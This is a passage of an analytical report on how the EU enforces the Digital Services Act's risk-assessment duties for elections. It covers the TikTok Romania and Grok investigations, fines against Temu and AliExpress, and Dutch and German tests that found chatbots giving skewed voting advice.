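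The Commission also offers to review a platform's measures before and after particular elections. The review resembles the GDPR's prior consultation, but companies can decline it and there is no waiting period. The Commission's feedback doesn't amount to a finding on compliance.

### The draft revision of November 2026

The European Commission consulted on revised election guidelines from 10 to 23 November 2026. The Commission's *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* attributes the update to the rapid development of generative AI and increasingly sophisticated manipulation. On 19 November the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, expected the Commission to adopt the new version before the end of the year.

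The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* summarises the proposals. Platforms should assess suspicious trends before they go viral and "test their algorithms for manipulation before every national election". They should also keep "a record of the changes made to their recommender systems" over the six months before a vote. Deepfakes "should be clearly labelled and keep their label when shared", and platforms should quickly remove illegal deepfakes of candidates. Platforms should set up dedicated channels for candidates and treat all candidates neutrally when dealing with threats and impersonation. Within 30 days of an election, they should report to the Commission and national authorities on how they reduced the risks, and publish a version of that report.

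The record of changes could be the most useful of these. Readers of the 2020 Facebook experiments would have learned about Meta's emergency changes from a dated list, and an investigator could use one to match a jump in one party's reach to a particular change. Six months is rather short, though. The record would have missed Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which came 21 months before Poland's next parliamentary election.

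Testing an algorithm "for manipulation", as proposed, only checks whether somebody can trick it, for example with thousands of fake accounts. The system in the hypothetical ranking change that favoured Party A could easily pass this test, because it worked as its engineers had built it to.

The 30-day report would arrive while people still remember the campaign, a clear improvement on the present delay. The 2024 guidelines already recommended a review after each election, with a public version, but set no deadline. Keeping labels on shared deepfakes isn't new either.

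### Three rounds of reports

Companies have published their assessments each November since 2024, with some appearing in the following weeks. The most detailed analysis of the election chapters is *From First to Second Iteration*, by two advocacy groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (2026). The groups are not neutral observers of the DSA, since the Commission's 2024 guidelines recommend drawing on their earlier proposals.

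They found that in the first round, most platforms wrote about disinformation during elections and little else. The reports largely left out polarisation, the role of influencers, the wrongful removal of political posts and the possibility that a feed amplifies some politicians more than others. Companies described their recommender systems in general terms and hardly analysed the risks. The formats also differed too much for readers to compare companies.

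For the second round, in November 2025, the two groups graded five companies on four benchmarks. They asked whether a report examined the platform's own design as a cause of harm, how broadly it interpreted civic discourse, whether an outsider could check that the mitigation measures worked, and how open it was about staff and consultation. The scale had five steps, from "very weak" to "very strong".

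| | Design as a cause | Breadth of civic discourse | Checkable mitigation | Staff and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

No grade in the table is higher than "limited", the middle of the scale, and the grades are lowest for checkable mitigation. None of the reports included baseline figures from before a measure took effect, amplification rates for political content, or a counterfactual analysis showing why the company chose one measure over another.

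All five platforms blamed election risks mainly on "bad actors" such as foreign governments, networks of fake accounts and people spreading lies. Google mentioned its recommender systems mostly to assert that they work safely. LinkedIn went further by considering whether its design could worsen harm, but largely concluded that its professional character protects it. TikTok described its feed more clearly than before and acknowledged that content can spread very fast, but disclosed no negative findings. Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although influencers and young users matter much more on Instagram.

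X, whose report the groups praised as well structured, scored as well as any other platform. That is a good reason to treat the grades as ratings of the reports, not of the platforms. A company with a harmful feed and a good drafting team could score higher than a careful company with a terse report. The grades also depend on two organisations' judgement, and another reader might have called some of the "weak" entries "limited". No judgement is needed, though, to see that a report lacks a number such as an amplification rate.

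Tech Policy Press, a policy journal quoted by the business news site PYMNTS, similarly found that no platform seemed fully open about its data and calculations. Some had blacked out their main moderation figures. *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*, Quaritsch's review of recent European elections, also concludes that gaps in transparency make the platforms' measures hard to evaluate.

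The platforms aren't solely responsible for the focus on bad actors. Article 34 requires them to analyse intentional manipulation, the 2024 guidelines repeatedly return to foreign interference, and the draft revision puts it first. Researchers and officials had also spent years treating disinformation as the main online threat to democracy before the DSA existed, so a compliance team looking for a respectable account of election risk would have found that one first. The threat is real, but focusing on it also suits companies because it places the blame on others.

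Some third-round reports were still missing at the start of December 2026. Scott and Jahangir found that child safety dominated those already published. They traced four topics through the reports of 12 services: the EU's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. They did not trace elections, which every report has to cover.

The filings touch on the deepfakes that worry election officials. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. It did not report how many AI videos users posted, so the share it caught is unknown. The labelled videos would be nearly all of them if users posted 80 million, but less than a tenth if they posted a billion. X acknowledged that AI can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it again blamed bad actors, treating this mostly as a problem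 of images made elsewhere, while the Commission was investigating X's own chatbot.

The reports on children give some reason to hope that the election chapters will improve. Most companies now compare their practices with the Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors, which they had not done a year earlier. They may take these guidelines seriously because the Commission uses them as a benchmark when it enforces the law. The Commission presented its 2024 election guidelines more cautiously, as best practice for the time being.

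### The regulators' own reports

Article 35 also requires the European Board for Digital Services, working with the Commission, to publish a yearly report on the most prominent systemic risks and best practices for reducing them. The first report appeared on 18 November 2025. According to Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, national regulators and the Commission had spent a year going through the platforms' documents.

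The Board's report disappointed people who had hoped it would set a standard. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a paper from a Berlin research institute for internet and society, criticises how the Board documented its sources and calls the report largely a descriptive compilation. Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy say the chapter on elections repeated the platforms' own account that manipulators cause the harm and the design is neutral. They also worry that a regulator that declines to set expectations will seem patient, and that companies will respond by polishing their procedures.

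In its second report, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) covered assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines. It again declined to call any practice "best" or "good", and stated in bold type that nothing in the report was guidance on compliance. The section on civic discourse and elections takes up about two of the report's more than 60 pages. The Board acknowledged that companies seeking engagement may make design choices that aggravate systemic risks. It developed the point for children, whom engagement-driven feeds may expose to compulsive use and harmful content. The same reasoning would apply to a feed that rewards political attacks.

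Fact-checkers were more positive. *Elections, health, scams* (2026), from the EFCSN, a network of European fact-checking organisations that had contributed evidence, welcomed the report as confirmation that disinformation is a recurring risk to elections and public health. The network's members check false claims, so an account centred on false claims suits them.

The Board has reason to be cautious, because a company under investigation could cite an endorsed best practice in its defence. A list of approved methods could also discourage the development of better ones while researchers still disagree about which baseline to measure a feed against. But the law requires best practices every year, and the Board has now published two reports without any.

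### The platforms' side

Companies can fairly say that nobody has told them how to assess effects on civic discourse. The Act names this risk without defining it, and the Board refuses to give guidance. Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy themselves found the variety among the first reports understandable, since a rigid template might have hidden problems that a freer format revealed. The lack of guidance was a good excuse in 2024 but has become a weaker one. Twitter's researchers published a workable measure of political amplification in 2021, which companies can use without the Commission's permission.

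Another objection to disclosure is that it could reveal trade secrets. The DSA accepts this in principle. It lets platforms delete such information from their public reports. Article 40 lets approved researchers request a platform's data, but the platform can ask the national regulator to amend a request if answering it would endanger trade secrets or security. A rival would certainly like to know how a successful feed weighs its signals, but a platform can publish the results of its ranking without revealing those weights. Twitter published its amplification figures for parties in seven countries, and nobody could have rebuilt the algorithm from them.

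The Commission treated one platform's risk assessment report as confidential under a general presumption, without examining its contents. The European Ombudsman found this to be maladministration and recommended that the Commission review the report individually and release as much of it as possible.

The platforms' most serious argument against disclosure, at least for some kinds of information, is that it could help manipulators. If a company disclosed that it investigates a group of accounts once 50 of them post the same text within an hour, the next campaign would stay below that number. Only regulators need to know it. It's much harder to see how a manipulator would benefit from learning which party gained reach in a test. Knowing how the ranking works does help people exploit it, but secrecy gives limited protection. By 2019, Spanish and Polish parties had worked out, without reading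 any of Facebook's documents, that attacks did well on the platform.

Companies have another reason to be vague, which they are less likely to mention. If a company stated that a feature probably helped one party, the statement would be public, and opponents, journalists and lawyers could quote it. After the New Mexico ruling against Facebook, a cautious lawyer might prefer that the company not look for such an effect. The DSA discourages this a little, because an auditor can object to an assessment that avoids the subject. The company must also keep its supporting documents for at least three years, but it will have none for a test it never ran.

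### An assessment that outsiders could check

Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy want platforms to publish measurable indicators, including amplification data, and to explain why they chose one measure over another. They want the Commission to set minimum requirements for these disclosures and to demand the data when a report omits it. Article 40 already lets the Commission ask a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender system.

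The information they ask for would fit into a small table. For example, the platform in the invented case could test two alternatives to its ranking change on random groups of users before launch, and report how each affected the two parties' reach and the total number of likes and comments.

| Version | Party A's reach | Party B's reach | Gap in points | Likes and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
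| Planned change | +50% | +10% | 40 | +4% |
| Half the weight for friends' comments | +24% | +6% | 18 | +2% |
| Political posts exempt | −6% | −5% | 1 | +3% |

Each row compares a version with the old ranking, which is the missing baseline, so together the rows form the counterfactual analysis. Exempting political posts reduces the extra activity by one percentage point and closes almost the whole gap. A company that launched the planned change anyway would have to explain why that point was worth more than fair reach for the parties. It might have a good answer, for example that its software cannot reliably tell which posts are political and the exemption would bury local news as well. Readers could judge that answer, and an auditor could check the figures.

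The data are less sensitive than those Italy's authority objected to. The platform needs to know which accounts belong to parties and candidates, which is public information, and how many users in each random group saw their posts. It doesn't need to know any user's politics. Article 38 also requires platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, and a platform could randomly assign users to that version as a second baseline.

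Such a table would not show a change in what the parties write, such as the turn to attacks after 2018, so the platform would also have to interview the parties. The DSA's preamble already suggests consulting groups that a risk may affect, and a few interviews would cost much less than the audit.

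## TikTok in Romania and Grok on X: enforcing the duty to assess

Nobody has published such a table for Romania's presidential election of November 2024, in which a fringe candidate came first after videos promoting him spread on TikTok. The European Commission opened a case against TikTok that December, and in January 2026 it opened one against X over the chatbot Grok. By early December 2026 it had decided neither case, but it had fined two shopping platforms a total of €750 million, at least partly for assessing their risks badly.

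### The annulled vote

The candidate, independent nationalist Călin Georgescu, won the first round on 24 November and was due to face Elena Lasconi in a run-off on 8 December. Two days before the run-off, Romania's Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the first round. The judges relied partly on intelligence findings, now declassified, that Russian influence operations had manipulated social media in Georgescu's favour. They applied Romanian electoral law, not the DSA.

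Meanwhile, the Commission asked TikTok for information on 29 November, ordered it to preserve data on 5 December and opened formal proceedings on 17 December (Albert, 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*). That is fast for a regulator, but Romanians had voted more than three weeks before the proceedings opened.

The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* reproduces the announcement. The Commission suspects that TikTok failed to properly assess the risks to the election or do enough to reduce them, which would breach Articles 34 and 35. The case covers TikTok's feed, mainly its exposure to fake accounts and automated manipulation. It also covers TikTok's handling of paid political content, which the company's own rules prohibit. The Commission is also examining whether TikTok considered regional and linguistic features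 of national elections.

The Commission thus framed the case around outsiders who abuse the service, much as the platforms do in their own reports. This framing does not easily cover the possibility that the feed favoured Georgescu simply because people watched his videos to the end.

### TikTok's assessments and its auditor

Before opening the case, the Commission analysed the risk assessments TikTok sent it in 2023 and 2024, along with internal documents and the company's replies to questions. The yearly assessments were therefore of some use as evidence, even though the public could not yet read the 2024 one. TikTok's 2023 report listed election misinformation as a "Tier 1" priority, so the company can hardly argue that it did not foresee the risk and has to argue instead that its measures were good enough.

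TikTok's independent auditor, KPMG, should have been able to help with that question, but it gave no opinion on how the company managed its risks. According to Albert, KPMG cited the Commission's open proceedings against TikTok, presumably ones older than the Romanian case, and wrote that it could not finish without documents explaining the "benchmarks/criteria" behind those proceedings.

This is a defensible position for an auditor, whose job is to check conduct against a standard. But the Commission had published no standard for managing election risks, and one would most likely come from a decision in a case like this one. KPMG was therefore waiting for the Commission, which received no independent opinion on the company it was about to investigate.

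### What the feed did for Georgescu

There is good evidence that TikTok showed users a lot of content about Georgescu. The campaign group Global Witness tested the "For You" feed, the main screen of videos TikTok selects from across the platform, and found that it gave him much more prominence than Lasconi. There is also good evidence that people tried to manipulate the feed. Romanian intelligence described a coordinated campaign by more than 25,000 accounts. Quaritsch adds that some influencers took money to promote a candidate without disclosing it, and that political videos circulated under entertainment labels.

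The evidence that the feed determined the election result is much weaker. A test account can record what the feed shows but not why. If a surprise candidate becomes the main topic of conversation, a feed based on people's interests will show more of him even without manipulation. Albert treats the balance between malign actors and ordinary user behaviour as an open question.

The campaign also ran beyond TikTok. Organisers used the messaging app Telegram to send material to thousands of volunteers and told them to personalise it before posting, which kept spam filters from recognising it. Other researchers found similar coordinated campaigns on Meta's platforms and signs of a link to Google's advertising. Sending volunteers a script is not necessarily illegal, and political parties commonly do something similar.

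Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) cites a TikTok report on a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that posted comments in bulk to promote Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR. TikTok dates the network to December 2024, but it is also unclear whether that is when the accounts were active or when TikTok removed them. If they were active only then, they came too late to affect the first round, but if TikTok removed them then, they may have affected it.

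The most useful missing data is a comparison of the reach of each candidate's videos under TikTok's normal feed and under some alternative. Only TikTok could produce it, and it would measure exposure, not votes. There is good evidence that Georgescu had wide exposure and that there was an attempt to inflate it. It is plausible that he won because of them, but this is unproven and may remain so.

### The case since 2024

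TikTok made changes under pressure. It improved its detection and labelling of political accounts and assembled a team of 120 experts for Romania's elections in May 2025. The Romanian regulator, ANCOM, held a round table and a stress test with the platforms in March of that year. The Commission had issued no decision, so the pressure came from the open case, although Romania Insider writes that the Commission "forced" TikTok to make some changes. None of the announced changes lets outsiders see how much reach each candidate gets.

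In January 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told two Romanian members of the European Parliament that her staff were still collecting facts and data. One of the two, Dan Barna, answered that Europe needs "rapid response mechanisms, not post-factum findings".

The case was still open on 8 October 2026, when Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier discussed it in Brussels. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that the Commission was asking TikTok for much more evidence and that other European elections might also provide some. Regnier stressed that the aim was not to decide who should have won the election.

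### Fines, interim measures and commitments

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA, three times the GDPR's percentage limit for a missing DPIA. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). On sales of $186 billion, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

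A fine comes at the end of a long procedure. The Commission opens proceedings, gathers evidence and sends the company preliminary findings. The company may then read the file and reply, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission still thinks the company broke the law, it adopts a non-compliance decision, with or without a fine, and the company has to submit a plan to fix the breach. The DSA sets no deadline for any of these steps.

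One way the Commission can act before proceedings end is to order interim measures, which are temporary orders for urgent cases where users risk serious damage and a breach seems likely at first sight. The threat of such an order can be enough to change a platform's conduct. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users with vouchers for watching videos, in France and Spain without first sending the Commission an assessment of the scheme's risks. The Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them itself within days. By August it had promised to keep the scheme out of the EU.

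This is the closest the DSA has come to a power to stop a feature. That power would be much harder to use on a political feed. TikTok lost little by dropping a voucher scheme, and no candidate depended on it. An order to change the ranking two weeks before a vote would reduce one side's exposure, and that side would call it election interference, with some justification.

Commitments are promises that a company offers and the Commission makes binding. They end the case without a ruling on whether the company broke the law. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that TikTok settled a case about its advertising archive this way in December 2025. TikTok agreed to show advertisements in full and to update the archive within 24 hours.

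Settling is quicker, but Alvarado Rincón complains in *The DSA Alone Won't Save Democracy* that civil society groups have no part in the negotiations and that the public sees only press releases. A settlement in the Romanian case might improve TikTok's conduct at the next election, but it would not show KPMG or other platforms what an adequate assessment looks like.

### Grok and the assessment before launch

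In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok, a chatbot built into the platform, to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to undress the people pictured, some of whom were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

The Commission announced an investigation on 26 January 2026. It is examining, among other things, whether X made a special assessment of Grok's functions and sent it to the Commission before adding them to the platform. Failures to do so would be breaches "if proven", according to the text on IT-Online, but the Commission has not found that X skipped the assessment.

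The suspicion is reasonable because Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports listed Grok as a risk, though X could still have done a separate assessment that does not appear in them. X could also argue that Grok is a different service. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system, which the DSA also covers. She worries that platforms could otherwise choose which of their services to assess.

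X's reports also show a weakness in the rule on launches: it depends on the risks a company has already identified. X had classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item" and described its controls as adequate. A company that rates a danger as low one year can use that rating as an excuse not to reassess it when it adds an image generator the next year.

Images of this kind are not a democratic harm in the sense used here, but on the same day the Commission also extended its case against X, open since December 2023. It did so to ask whether X had assessed all the systemic risks of its recommender system, which include risks to elections, and those of a planned switch to a system based on Grok. This is the closest real case to the invented ranking change, since a platform is replacing the software that orders everybody's feed and a regulator is asking what it checked.

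As of 3 December 2026, the Commission had not decided the Grok case. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot secure consequences in a case where the content is so plainly illegal, it will struggle with disinformation and other contested harms.

### The fines so far

X also received the first fine under the DSA, €120 million in December 2025, for breaches that did not concern risk assessment. The Commission found that X's blue check marks misled users because anyone could buy one without a meaningful identity check, that its advertising archive was incomplete, and that it kept researchers from public data.

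The Commission approved X's compliance plan in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Curierul Național's *DSA* (2026) describes the measures on advertising and researchers' access as now binding. Researchers' access could matter for elections, because X had refused requests for data to observe them, as Quaritsch notes. If X keeps to the plan, outsiders could check some of what its own reports leave out.

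The next fine was entirely about a bad assessment. On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese shopping platform Temu €200 million. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists what was wrong with Temu's 2024 assessment:

- Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service.
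- It had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products.
- It had not properly assessed whether its recommender system and its influencer programme could spread such products further.

The Commission supported the second point with test purchases. A testing organisation bought goods on Temu, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts a child could choke on.

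A fine of this size makes it risky for a company to treat the assessment as paperwork. Two of the three criticisms, the reliance on generalities and the neglect of the recommender system, would also apply to most platforms' election chapters. *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Temu's improvement plan, which the Commission accepted on 26 October, includes a platform-specific risk analysis and "reliable metrics". Temu got four months to produce an interim assessment, which would arrive about 28 months after the case began.

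The EU fined AliExpress, another Chinese-owned marketplace, €550 million on 20 July 2026 for both assessing its risks poorly and doing too little about them. Among other things, AliExpress had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspect products, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). The company told DW that it plans to appeal, so the EU's judges may have to decide how thorough an assessment must be.

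### TikTok's "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026 the Commission published preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed. It alleges that the feed responds to interest in a subject by offering more and more of it, which can hurt people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, and the harm they allege comes from the repetition.

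TikTok had recognised the problem in its 2025 assessment, under the name "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains why that was not enough. TikTok gave a single rating to a broad category that also included excessive use and social comparison, putting the risk at medium-high before its safeguards and medium afterwards. It justified the lower rating partly by the number of videos it had removed for breaking rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard spaces out similar videos that break no rules, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether someone still sees five sad videos in a row.

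An election assessment could easily make the same mistake. The number of fake accounts a platform has deleted does not measure how much reach its feed gave each party's genuine posts.

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes how officials built the case. They spent two and a half years developing their testing tools, obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They kept the exact methods secret so that platforms could not game them. One official said that they had not needed the algorithm itself, which suggests that a regulator can judge a feed without seeing its code.

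Martin also reports that TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group without the features meant to break up repetitive feeds. One user in that group was a 16-year-old American who killed himself in 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Withholding a safety feature from millions of people, including teenagers, is quite different from keeping a holdback group on last year's ranking algorithm.

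The findings are provisional, and TikTok can contest them. It called earlier findings about its addictive design, published in February, "categorically false".

### Germany and Poland in 2025

The Commission had a chance to apply the lessons of Romania within three months, when Germany held an early election on 23 February 2025. X's owner, Elon Musk, campaigned openly for the far-right AfD through posts, a newspaper article and an interview with its leader on X. Critics suspected that he might also adjust the feed in its favour.

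On 17 January the Commission ordered X to hand over internal documents on its recommender system and recent changes to it. It also ordered X to preserve documents about any changes until the end of the year, and asked for technical access to check how posts went viral. These orders were well aimed, because if X did alter the ranking, there should be a record. But German voters learned nothing from the orders before they voted, and the Commission has published no finding since.

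Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, held a round table with the platforms and then a stress test on 31 January. Alvarado Rincón lists the invented scenarios it used, which covered deepfakes, coordinated fake accounts, incitement to violence and harassment meant to silence people. She mentions no scenario in which the platform itself favoured a party, which is what people suspected X of doing. The election result was in line with opinion polls, which had shown no major swings, so if X's feed had an effect, it was probably not dramatic.

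In Poland's presidential election that May, observers found accounts impersonating candidates, and TikTok videos alleging fraud drew millions of views. A foreign campaign also appears to have bought Facebook advertisements. Quaritsch compared the Romanian, German and Polish votes and found that observers of all three had reported large differences in how widely candidates' posts spread. The platforms said their safeguards worked. Outsiders could point to failures but lacked the data to show whether these amounted to breaches.

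The DSA doesn't oblige platforms to give candidates balanced reach. Differences in reach may matter more in future, because Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in October 2025. Candidates whose posts get little reach on those companies' platforms can no longer buy advertisements there to make up for it.

### Why no election case has ended

| Case | Opened | What the Commission has ruled on | Stage in early December 2026 |
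|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | Check marks, advertising archive, data access | €120 million fine |
| TikTok, "For You" feed | February 2024 | Assessment and mitigation, mental health | Preliminary findings |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | Assessment and mitigation, illegal products | €550 million fine |
| Meta | April 2024 | Assessment and mitigation, scam advertisements | Preliminary findings |
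| Temu | October 2024 | Assessment, illegal products | €200 million fine |
| TikTok, Romania | December 2024 | Nothing yet | Open |
| X, Grok | January 2026 | Nothing yet | Open |

The three fines took between 19 and 28 months, so the Romanian case is not unusually old at almost two years. But TikTok still has no preliminary findings on Romania, while Temu had them after nine months. Even the last stage of the Temu case, from the fine to an accepted plan, took five months. That is longer than most campaigns and much longer than the two weeks between a first round and a run-off.

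Nobody can prove that a feed changed an election result, which is one explanation for the delay, but the law does not require such proof. The Commission fined Temu for its poor assessment without tracing any injury to a faulty charger, and it could do the same to a platform that never checked whether its feed favoured a candidate. The difficulty of proof probably matters more politically, since people would read any ruling against TikTok as a verdict on whether the court was right to cancel an election.

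The lack of benchmarks is a stronger explanation. A charger passes or fails a safety test, but no law sets out how much more reach one candidate may get than another. The Commission's election guidelines recommend measures without benchmarks for judging whether they worked. Alvarado Rincón mentions a set proposed by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Google and Microsoft. Quaritsch hopes that a first decision on elections will supply an official benchmark, but the Commission would then have to write the standard and apply it in the same case.

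Limited staff must explain part of the delay, since the Commission supervises about 25 of the world's largest services and needed two and a half years to prepare one case about one feed. But in 2026 it issued at least seven fines or sets of preliminary findings, on unsafe goods, children, compulsive use and scams. A staff shortage can explain delays in general, but not why election cases come last.

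American pressure may have led European Commission officials to prefer subjects on which accusations of censorship sound weak, such as scam advertisements, which few people will defend as free speech. Officials in Donald Trump's administration have threatened trade retaliation if the EU fines American platforms, and Republicans describe the DSA as censorship. The House Judiciary Committee's website carries a copy of the Commission's decision against X that still bears instructions to shred it. The pressure has not stopped the Commission from acting against American companies, including X and Meta.

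The Meta case allows a rough comparison. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over both deceptive advertisements and the visibility of political content on Facebook and Instagram. On 3 December 2026 it issued preliminary findings on the advertisements, criticising Meta for leaving its account of the risk largely unchanged through four yearly reports (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It has published nothing comparable on political content. The company, the starting date and the American government were the same for both halves of the case, so the subject probably explains the difference. It is harder to tell from outside whether officials lacked a standard for political reach or were wary of setting one.

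## Chatbots as voting advisers: the Dutch data protection authority's test

Online voting aids, which several European countries have had for years, provide a yardstick for judging voting advice, whereas the European Commission has none for how much reach a feed may give a candidate. The best-known Dutch aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, have users answer about 30 questions and show which parties gave the most similar answers, using public methods. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), used them to check the advice of AI chatbots. The AP measured political distortion, which none of the authorities that objected to Facebook's reminders had done.

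The Dutch data protection authority (AP) could run the test because its role extends beyond data protection. According to Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker* (2026), an interior ministry memo, it did so as the country's coordinating supervisor of AI and algorithms. The test needed no personal data because the AP made up the voters.

Some voters ask chatbots how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes a Los Angeles woman who faced dozens of local contests, photographed her ballot and turned to Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice.

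### Fifteen parties, two answers

The AP tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. It gave them the views of typical voters for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report 200 profiles per party, which would make 3,000 for the 15 parties in parliament. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports 1,500 fictitious voters and adds that the AP asked for the three best matches. The figures would agree if 1,500 profiles came from each voting aid, but neither outlet explains the difference.

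| Party | How often it came first |
|---|---|
| PVV (far right) | 30% |
| GroenLinks-PvdA (green and labour alliance) | 25% |
| D66, VVD, SP, PvdD | Much less often |
| CDA, BBB, SGP, DENK | Almost never |

The two percentages are from Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The authority's own release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), gives the two parties a combined share of over 56% overall and more than 80% for one unnamed chatbot. If all four chatbots received the same profiles, the other three must have averaged about 48%.

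If the profiles were spread evenly over 15 parties, a perfect adviser would have put each party first about 7% of the time and any two parties about 13%. The chatbots chose these two more than four times as often. Some of that could come from confusing parties with similar programmes, but the CDA (the Christian Democrats) almost never came first even when a profile matched its views exactly.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on the left and one on the right had "sucked up" the votes in their corners. He said this happened because a language model predicts likely words, so it picks a party that fits the general direction of someone's views and looks like a safe choice. That would favour parties people write about a lot, though the small right-wing party JA21 also came up surprisingly often despite having received much less coverage.

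The AP concluded that chatbots are currently unsuitable as voting aids. It warned voters against using them this way and called on the companies to prevent it. Van der Burgt wanted chatbots to refuse requests for voting advice, as they do when someone asks how to make a weapon. The AP issued no order and imposed no fine.

### Did it matter?

Nobody knows how many people followed the advice. On 29 October, eight days after the warning, D66 narrowly won the election and the CDA went from five seats to 18, although the chatbots had rarely recommended either party. This is only weak evidence that the advice had little effect, because both parties might have done even better without it.

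If one Dutch voter in 20 asked a chatbot, and one in ten of those switched to the party it named, about 50,000 votes would move. If 30% of them went to the PVV instead of 7%, the party would gain nearly 12,000 extra votes, or about a sixth of a parliamentary seat. This is a rough calculation. The one-in-20 and one-in-ten rates are invented, and the 7% comes from evenly spread profiles, which real voters do not match. The effect would grow in proportion to the number of people who ask.

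### The 2026 repeat and a home-made voting aid

The AP repeated the test before the municipal elections of 18 March 2026. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the software company Beeble, reports that the AP added Claude to the four earlier chatbots and that fewer than 1% of recommendations named a local party rather than a national one. Local parties, which exist in only one town or region, together usually win around a third of the municipal vote. According to Beeble, the chatbots also attributed positions to parties that did not hold them.

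This failure was worse than the first. A chatbot that confuses two national parties at least has plenty of text about both, but it may have almost none about a party in a town of 40,000 people.

The ministry's memo describes keus.nl, a voting aid built with AI that drew complaints in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen. Local media reported that AI-generated voting aids were showing parties that did not exist and asking about subjects a town council does not decide. The creator took keus.nl offline, calling it an interesting experiment that still had too many flaws. The ministry noted that it had no means to ban or regulate such tools.

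Neither the authority's release nor the long article by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien includes replies from the companies. After the first test, the interior ministry (BZK) opened talks with the big chatbot providers, and the minister, Pieter Heerma, reported on the talks to parliament on 4 March. In answers to parliament later that month, the ministry said it relied on dialogue and public awareness because national law still offered too little to regulate general chatbots as voting aids.

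### A German test with a kinder result

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, reached a more favourable conclusion using real people's views. They used the answers of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election and taken part in a large academic survey. Respondents gave their positions on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy on a scale from 1 to 11, and rated how much each issue mattered to them from 1 to 5. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash these answers, but not the respondents' age, sex or party loyalty, and asked it to recommend a party to each person.

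Their yardstick was a formula of the kind that voting aids use:

Congruence with party j = −Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position as judged by academic experts, and w is how important the issue is to the voter. A score of zero means perfect agreement. For example, a hypothetical voter wants generous social services (position 9, importance 4), strict immigration rules (position 9, importance 4) and an even balance between growth and climate protection (position 6, importance 2). On these three issues, Party P's positions are 4, 11 and 11, and Party Q's are 8, 8 and 7.

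| Issue | Distance to P × importance | Distance to Q × importance |
|---|---|---|
| Social services | 5 × 4 = 20 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Immigration | 2 × 4 = 8 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Climate | 5 × 2 = 10 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Congruence | −38 | −10 |

Party Q is a much better match. An adviser that matches the phrase "strict on immigration" to the party best known for it would choose Party P.

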